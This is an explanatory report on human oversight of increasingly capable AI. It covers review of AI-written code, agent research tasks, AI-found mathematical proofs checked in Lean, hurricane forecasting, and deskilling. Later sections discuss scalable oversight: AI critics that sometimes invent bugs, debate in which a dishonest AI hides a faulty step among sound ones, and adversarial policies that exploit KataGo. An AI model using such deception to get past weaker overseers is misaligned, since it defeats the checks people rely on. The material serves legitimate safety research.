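| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. Almost all the extra pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

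A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and an automated reviewer may already have caught the obvious faults. The company's records don't show whether the reviewer read the code before clicking "approve". But reviewers almost certainly had less time for each pull request, since the load per reviewer doubled and the changes got larger.

The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps automated review worked well, or the silent approvals had never caught many problems. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, but that does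 not show that human review was unnecessary.

This company also had conditions that favoured AI, including unlimited budgets for the tools and many new repositories (stores of a project's code). The gain was large in repositories created since 2022 and small, possibly zero, in older ones.

#### Review in open-source projects

Reviewers of open-source software also let much AI-assisted work through without comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed when people worked without AI.

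*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so who submits the work may matter more than whether AI wrote it.

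The review rate for the people the paper calls "fleet operators" was much lower, and it fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so fleet operators already worked with less review than others. The spread of agents may explain the later fall, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between fleet operators and others.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

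Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra output further in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

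| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production combines human effort with the output of the previous stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra AI output is a poor replacement for a person's work at the next stage.

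A simplified version with a single stage shows how strong this limit is. Let *A* be the amount of work arriving from the AI and *H* the human effort at the next stage, and give them equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives output of

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the AI's work raises *Y* by 21%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26% unless people also put in more effort or needed to do less at that stage. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights, the gain from AI work alone is limited as long as the stage depends on human effort.

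The results fit this explanation but don't show which human step holds releases back. It could be reviewing code, deciding what users want, or deciding when a product is ready. A release may contain more than it used to, so the number of releases could understate the growth in software. But lines of code surely overstate it, because an agent can write a long program where a short one would do.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and faster review would not solve either problem.

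### Which research tasks agents finish alone

AI companies want agents to do research as well as write code. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours.

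The average combines very different success rates on different types of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Agents were much better here at watching than at building, the reverse of what one might expect. Monitoring a training run is itself a form of supervision. A researcher who used to watch the run all evening may now need to respond only when the agent reports a problem, but still spend a great deal of time on inference code.

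A supervisor can't delegate only the 46% of tasks that will succeed, because nobody knows beforehand which ones they are. If an agent returns ten finished-looking pieces of work and five are wrong, the supervisor has to check all ten. Separating tasks by type helps, since a monitoring task is much more likely to succeed than an inference task. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If they give agents harder work as the models improve, the average will understate the improvement.

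### Who decides what to try next

Many expect agents to carry out research while people judge what to try next. OpenAI's description of its own work in September fits this expectation. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of the text OpenAI's agents produced.

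However, that share is weak evidence about who plans. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines. People might also set priorities because OpenAI wants them in charge, whether or not they would choose better than a model.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this judgement directly. It defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problem and measures the other two abilities on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

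The test separates taste from programming skill by splitting the work in two. A "Researcher", either a person or the model being tested, describes an experiment. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to do next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared every model with the best expert attempt at that task. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

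So when the problem is fixed and progress is easy to score, people no longer have an advantage in choosing experiments. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months. Eight tasks are too few to rank similar models with much confidence, and each used far less computing power than the largest research projects.

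In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A supervisor could help by asking for a repeat before accepting a small gain.

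Models also did worse when they had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, chance could explain the drop. The experts in the comparison had seen their scores, so the model would probably compare better with experts working under the same conditions. But real research often lacks a clear score, and this result suggests that the headline multiplier would be lower there.

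The evidence that people are more original than the models is weaker than it first appears. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the experts' submissions contained none either. The experts tuned known methods in 20% of cases, combined them in 72% and modified them in 8%. Inventing a new method may have been a poor use of 40 hours of computing on these tasks.

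TasteVal does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. People may still be better at that, though neither OpenAI nor Jaffe and Sherburn provide a comparison showing this. The original expectation was too broad, because agents can already choose many of the next steps within a project. People choose the project, define success, and decide whether the result justifies spending more.

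### Jobs redesigned around AI

Outside software, organisations have to decide what people should do with the time that AI saves. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) explored this for the UK Civil Service. They extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do.

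Differences between tasks within the same job accounted for 65.3% of the variation, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. A department that used job titles to decide which staff should supervise AI would therefore often get it wrong, because most jobs mix work that AI could do with work that it could not.

The researchers then asked a language model to redesign 10,000 of these jobs. Its proposals changed how people would spend their time:

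| Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30.0% | 24.6% |
| Assurance (checking that work meets the required standard) | 8.7% | 14.5% |

In a 37-hour week, an employee would spend about two hours less on administration and two hours more on assurance. Assurance increased because, in the model, reviewing the AI's output mostly replaced the tasks that AI could do. For example, somebody would still have to check the letters or summaries that an employee no longer wrote.

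The model filled much of the remaining time with routine reporting and monitoring. Ledingham and colleagues attribute this to its instructions, which did not include assigning people the work they do better than AI. Current AI could do much of the added work too, so the redesigned jobs were nearly as open to automation as the original jobs.

These designs are a language model's proposals, and nobody has put them into practice. "Review the AI's output" may just be an easy phrase for the model to produce whenever it removes a task. A manager who knew the job might use the freed time for visiting sites or talking to the public. The model also did not have to show that two extra hours of checking would catch enough mistakes to be worthwhile.

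In a second exercise, the model redesigned 80 teams while also reducing their size. It merged overlapping jobs, which cut the number of distinct roles by 17.7% and the number of staff by 6.4%. It removed junior and middle-ranking posts, and much of the new work for the remaining staff was again overseeing AI. Senior staff would do more of the checking, and fewer people would gain experience of the work they might later have to check.

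## When the AI outperforms every person at the task

Senior staff can check an agent's letters or code because they could have written them, but nobody can check work that way when the AI outperforms every person at the task. AI is now better than the best people at chess, parts of mathematics, and forecasting hurricane paths, yet people still have work to do in all three.

### Chess after Deep Blue

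In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Kasparov then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but chooses the moves. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and it ended 3–3. By Kasparov's account, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Six games are too few to be sure, but the computers may have evened the match by stopping both players from blundering.

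A person could help the chess programs of that time because they searched only a limited number of moves ahead and could miss a threat that took effect just beyond that limit. Programmers call this weakness the horizon effect. A grandmaster could plan further ahead and use the program to check the plan for mistakes.

Freestyle tournaments went further and let any mixture of people and computers enter. The best-known series ran online from 2005 to 2008 and paid out 132,000 euros. Two American amateurs skilled with chess software won the first event, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

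That result shows that method mattered more than playing strength in 2005, when engines were much weaker. People still cite it as evidence that a human partner improves a chess engine, but the later record is less favourable. In the Ultimate Challenge, a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine called Zor came first and the best human-computer team came third. One tournament can't settle whether a human partner helps, since teams also differ in hardware.

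Opinions from those years conflict. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others struggled to see any major advantage for a human-computer team over a computer alone. In 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines. The writer James Bridle claimed in 2018 that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. The results of the 2017 tournament suggest otherwise.

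Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared ordinary, human-computer and engine-only chess tournaments in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*. They found that traditional chess skill stopped being an advantage once players had engines, but new and lasting differences appeared in how well people worked with the engines. Even the best human partner, however, may add nothing to the strongest engine.

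The gap in strength explains why. Chess ratings predict a player's average score against an opponent rated *D* points higher as

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400))

The best chess engines are rated about 3,600 and the best people about 2,850, so a person would be expected to score about 1% against an engine. This is only a rough guide because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Someone rated 750 points below an engine will rarely be right to override it. They could compare several engines or give one more time on a difficult position, but software can do that too.

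Any small contribution that people still make is also hard to measure. Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use engines, and the great majority of top-level games end in draws. If a person's ideas improve a position that the engine would have drawn anyway, the result doesn't change.

Superhuman programs can still have weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find mistakes in KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The program played Go badly, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer. Someone who knows about such a flaw could therefore improve on a program that is far stronger on average, though in this case it took another program to find it.

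### Three results from autumn 2026

A chess engine's move is hard to verify, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved many problems that no one had managed to solve. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. It had therefore outperformed mathematicians only on particular problems.

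#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the logic problem 3-SAT, there are three ways to satisfy each condition, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some way of making each variable true or false meets every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

Researchers had found faster methods, but the exponent still grew in proportion to *n*. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

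OpenAI announced on October 26 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm grows no faster than a constant times

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any proposed *c*. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm will never speed up a real computation.

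The algorithm's importance is theoretical. Researchers had proved many other problems hard by assuming the hypothesis was true. Those proofs no longer establish that the problems are hard, though they may still be. The algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for famous problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Whether P equals NP remains open.

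Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, generating 14 million tokens (pieces of text). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The public record for the paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

#### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The list −7, 1, 2, 5 has three that do, since −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and its textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

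Many computer scientists believed that nobody could lower either exponent. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a two-year-old draft that describes the reasons for this belief as fairly weak. Many people had tried and failed, but no theorem linked either problem to a class as large as NP, so there was less reason to think a faster method was impossible.

An internal Anthropic model found faster methods for both 3SUM and APSP. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026, written with Josh Alman) gives the new exponents as 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM method would save about 1% of the steps if nothing else about the method changed. Halving the steps would require a list of about 2^1,250 numbers. As with 3-SAT, the result matters because it removes a supposed limit.

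#### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need. The best-known examples depend on a hidden pattern, such as a sequence that repeats. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked nearly two decades ago whether a quantum computer could have the same advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern. The new proof shows that a quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage on these questions.

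The argument turns the question into one about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at a string of bits *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2*T*. In Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup behind the proof gives a small example with four bits:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

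The influence of a bit is the change in *f* when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping bit 4 always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 3 changes *f* by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. The theorem guarantees that, however many bits there are, some bit has a substantial influence unless *f* is nearly constant.

An ordinary computer can use this to simulate the quantum one. It repeatedly reads the most influential bit and works out the remaining polynomial, until no influential bit is left. The polynomial is then nearly constant, so the computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to output yes. For nearly all inputs, the number of bits it has to read grows only as a fixed power of *T*.

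#### Who did what

| | Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3SUM and shortest paths | Aaronson-Ambainis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who posed the question | Impagliazzo and Paturi | Computer scientists, over decades | Aaronson and Ambainis |
| Who found the answer | Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | An internal Anthropic model | Physical Superintelligence's system, running an internal Anthropic model |
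| How people or software checked it | Lean accepted formal versions of both proofs | Two specialists reworked the proof | Lean accepted the proof, and specialists read it |
| What people did next | Wrote simpler proofs | Simplified and strengthened it | Wrote a shorter explanation |

In all three cases, people had asked the question long before, and companies decided to use computing power on it. The AI then found the central argument. People's choice of problem is the reason anybody cared about the proofs, though it did not make them more correct.

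People's earlier ideas may have contributed more than the table suggests. Virginia Vassilevska Williams thought of an approach to a related problem in 2019, and her student Shyan Akmal tried it without success and wrote up his attempts. The Anthropic model's proof used the same approach. Vassilevska Williams later gave Akmal's notes and a 1982 paper containing the missing ingredient to two publicly available Claude models. Each reached the key result in two prompts and about an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts.

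She ran the successful version only once per model, and she knew which old paper to attach because she had already seen the proof. But the test suggests that a human idea could let a model succeed when it was not quite strong enough on its own. The stronger internal model apparently didn't need the unpublished notes.

### What the Lean proof checker certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Persuasive wording can't make it accept a false step, so people can rely on the result without trusting the AI that wrote the proof or understanding any of it.

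But Lean has no way to tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose mathematicians want to show that an algorithm solves 3-SAT in at most *C* × 2^(*n*/100) steps. These two statements look alike:

- There is a number *C* such that, for every *n*, the algorithm takes at most *C* × 2^(*n*/100) steps.
- For every *n*, there is a number *C* such that the algorithm takes at most *C* × 2^(*n*/100) steps.

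The first would be a major discovery. The second is true of trying every assignment, because *C* can grow with *n*. Lean would accept a valid proof of either. A definition can cause the same problem. If the formal definition of a "step" counted an enormous search as one step, almost any algorithm would look fast.

Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version of the 3-SAT result and found that it states the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound still grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every positive *c*, so Lean has certified that the hypothesis is false, but not the exact speed that OpenAI announced.

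Anthropic used AI for this comparison too. According to the company's paper, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed proof. Instances of one model are likely to misread a definition in the same way, so an independent reader would be a better safeguard than another copy.

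People can still make this check because they need to understand only the theorem and the definitions it relies on. They can skip the proof, which is usually much longer. For the Aaronson-Ambainis result, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version while Jim Halverson, one of the project's leaders, rechecked the proof.

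### Simplifying, strengthening and understanding

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Both used slower algorithms than OpenAI's to make the argument easier to follow. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler refutation.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams made larger changes to the proof they received. The AI had rederived known results instead of citing them, used unnecessary algebra and left out many references. Its algorithm was also randomised, meaning that it relied on random choices. They replaced it with a deterministic one and extended the argument to a potentially harder problem. Their changes made the AI's result clearer and more general.

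AI can also do some of the work of tidying and strengthening proofs, so people's advantage there may be temporary. Physical Superintelligence's system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and then improved the result twice. The final version passed Lean's proof check.

Understanding is different, because if only an AI understands a proof, mathematicians know that the result is true but not why. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls a similar experience from 1985. As a new graduate student, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript for his adviser, Michael Sipser. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, which Fortnow couldn't give.

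The October releases left the whole field in this position. On October 7, Aaronson (2026) wrote that people had understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs, although several had Lean certificates. One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for years. In messages he quoted, she said she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked the model Astra what one central component was for, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the text.

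OpenAI has since asked specialists to organise this work. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the AI refuted, agreed to study the proof with Ryan Williams.

Specialists also have to explain what a result does not mean. After the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that the theorem rules out only a kind of speed-up that he and Ambainis already expected not to exist. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, or quantum simulations of chemistry.

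Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote this. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had gone through it. Four of them, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had proved a special case in August. They were not the first to solve the full problem, but their work on it was still useful because it left them well placed to write an explanation for everyone else.

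### Forecasting hurricanes

Nobody can prove a weather forecast in advance, but people can check it against the storm within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The center ranks the model among its best tools.

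Official storm forecasters compare several models before issuing a forecast, so their record is a test of whether people can improve on the accuracy of an AI they can consult. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares the official forecasts with those of DeepMind's model for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted storms' strength about as accurately.

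In predicting the path of a storm, people with access to the model did worse than the model alone. The comparison covers part of one season, and forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the margin could change a good deal. The forecasters also try not to move the predicted path back and forth every six hours, because people preparing for a storm need a forecast they can follow. This may make their forecasts less accurate.

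The center could use the model's path by default and have forecasters change it only when they have a specific reason. They could then record each change and check whether their changes reduce error overall.

A more accurate forecast of a hurricane's path would still leave decisions to people. Forecasters decide when the risk justifies a hurricane warning and which stretch of coast it should cover, and they explain the danger from wind, flooding and storm surge. Local and state officials decide whether to order an evacuation.

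The simplest model of that last decision compares two costs. Suppose an evacuation costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the hurricane arrives. If the probability of its arrival is *p*, evacuating is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If the loss *L* would be 20 times the cost *C* of evacuating, officials should evacuate at any probability *p* above 5%. The AI can improve the estimate of *p*, but *L* includes deaths and *C* includes the danger and expense of moving hospital patients, so somebody has to decide how to weigh these against each other. Two towns with the same forecast could reasonably choose differently if one has a large nursing home and a single road out.

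Even an accurate warning prevents few deaths if residents don't understand or believe it. If officials evacuate a town several times for storms that miss it, residents may stay home the next time. Lowry's comparison doesn't measure how well warnings are communicated or how residents respond, so the AI's better record on storm paths doesn't show that the public would be safer with the AI alone.

### Which answers people can check

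People can rely on a superhuman AI more safely when they can test its answer against something other than their own judgement, early enough for the test to be useful.

| Answer | What can test it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Deeper search by an engine, or the result of the game | Before or after the move |
| A formal proof | Lean | Before anybody relies on it |
| A hurricane's path | The storm | After people have decided whether to leave |
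| A plan to reorganise a hospital | Patients' results, mixed with many other influences | Years later, if at all |

The two possible answers to a 3-SAT problem can differ greatly in how hard they are to check. If an AI says that an assignment of true and false values meets every condition and supplies one, a person can check it against the list of conditions. If the AI says that no such assignment exists, there may be no short way to confirm it.

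The hospital plan is even harder to check. An AI might recommend closing a ward and expanding home care. Managers can't run the hospital both ways for ten years to compare the results, and they can't use a proof checker to find out whether they would regret the change. How convincing the plan sounds may not help them judge it, since a superhuman adviser could probably make a bad plan sound convincing too.

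#### AI critics

One proposal is to have a second AI look for faults in the first one's work. Finding a mistake in a long piece of work is often much harder than confirming one that somebody has pointed out. A manager may not notice that a hospital plan counts the same nurses twice, but can check this quickly once the second AI points to the two pages.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to criticise code. For mistakes that occurred naturally in AI-written code, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to people's in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it sometimes reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

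People therefore improved the result by rejecting criticisms that were wrong. This works only while they can tell a real fault from an invented one. They can often check a criticism of code by running a test, but they can't do that for most of a hospital plan.

#### Debate between AIs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers while a person judges. Each AI is trained to win. They hoped honesty would be the better strategy, because a false claim has a weak point somewhere and the opponent has a reason to expose it.

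Chess illustrates how this could help a weaker judge. A beginner can't tell which side is winning in a complicated position, but if two strong players continue the game from there, the beginner can see who delivers checkmate. The beginner has to understand only the end of one line of play, and that line is a good one because both players are trying to win.

For the hospital, one AI might argue that closing the ward will save money, and the other might object that the saving depends on an old estimate of nurses' travel time. If the first replies that the estimate is recent, the managers only have to look up its date.

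Complexity theory offers some support for the idea. A judge who can only check a short proof can settle problems in the class NP. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge could settle problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe to be a much larger class, by watching a debate between two perfect players. The result also assumes that the judge never misjudges the final step, but human judges sometimes do, and real AIs are not perfect debaters.

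Experiments have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. Two AI models that had the full text and could quote from it debated the answers. The human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as the theory predicts if truth has an advantage.

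The judges in that study lacked information, but a judge who oversees a superhuman AI may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared these situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. When the judge and debaters had the same information and differed only in ability, debate was sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting the judge answer alone.

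*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. It used four games and rated both models on a scale like the one used in chess. With a gap of 400 points, at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates. In the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in code, it succeeded less than 14% of the time.

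A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in a long argument, such as one with 100 steps of which 99 are sound. The honest opponent may suspect that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, and the judge will see only an impressive chain of reasoning. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a form of debate that avoids it in theory, in which one AI breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Their guarantee requires that small errors in those estimates don't change the overall conclusion much.

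These methods are better for managers than taking one AI's word, as long as managers treat the outcome as evidence. The methods should be most useful when a dispute depends on something people can look up or test. If it depends on a judgement only the AIs can make, managers still have to decide which AI sounds more convincing.

### Human ability and human standing

People keep some functions because they are good at them, and others because the result affects them, because they have authority over it, or because they want to know something. Here, "standing" means any of the last three reasons, which still apply even if the AI is better at everything.

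People's roles in choosing chess moves, finding proofs and predicting a storm's path depended on their ability. They have lost most of their advantage at these tasks, and in two of the three fields the evidence suggests that their changes now tend to make the AI's answer worse. Checking also depends on ability. Lean now checks the individual steps in formal proofs, but critics and debate may let people keep some of the checking elsewhere.

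People's role in setting goals depends mostly on their standing to make the choice. Mathematicians decide which questions they want answered, and residents and their officials decide how much risk justifies an evacuation. An AI could suggest a better question or point out that a town has misjudged its own interests, but the choice would still belong to the people concerned unless they decided to hand it over.

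Some roles depend partly on skill and partly on the people involved. An AI may become better than people at spotting an error in a formal statement, but what the statement was supposed to say depends on what people meant by it. An AI may also explain a proof better than any professor, but it can't understand the proof for the professor, and for many mathematicians understanding was the point of proving it. Similarly, chess engines have long played far better than people, who still play one another because they want to find out which person will win.

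The right to make a decision doesn't give a person the skill to make it well. An official may have every right to decide when a town should evacuate and still have to accept the AI's probability estimate without being able to check it.

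## How people lose skills, and when it matters

An official who can't check an AI's estimate may never have had the skill to do so. But using AI can also cause deskilling, which means that people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because an AI does the work that would have exercised it.

People who work with AI can lose skills in three ways. An experienced doctor's skill may decay, a junior programmer may never acquire a skill, and a profession may stop producing skilled people because beginners get too little work to learn from. The doctor may recover the skill with some practice, but a programmer who never learned to debug would have to learn it from the beginning. A profession that has stopped training people may need many years to recover.

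### The person who takes over has had the least practice

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who run automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the system and takes over when it fails.

People need skill to take over from an automated system, and automation removes the practice that maintains that skill. An operator who used to run a plant by hand knew how it responded to each adjustment, but after years of watching a screen, the same person is slower and less sure. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, so they probably need more skill than they did for ordinary running, even though they have lost some of it.

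*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) warns that the more reliable a system is, the more people stop practising the skills they would need if it failed. A reliable plant can still be safer overall. If failures drop from 12 a year to one every ten years, while the operator's chance of mishandling each one rises from 5% to 50%, accidents fall from 0.6 a year to 0.05. But whoever is on duty during a failure is in much more danger than before.

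Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by doing it manually. Their successors would not have that experience. Many people who supervise coding agents today are like that first generation, since they learned to program before agents existed.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can make an existing skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

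The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study.

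The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

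In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in those trials may have lost skills too. But a change in patients or workload would also lower the second period's detection rates, both with and without AI.

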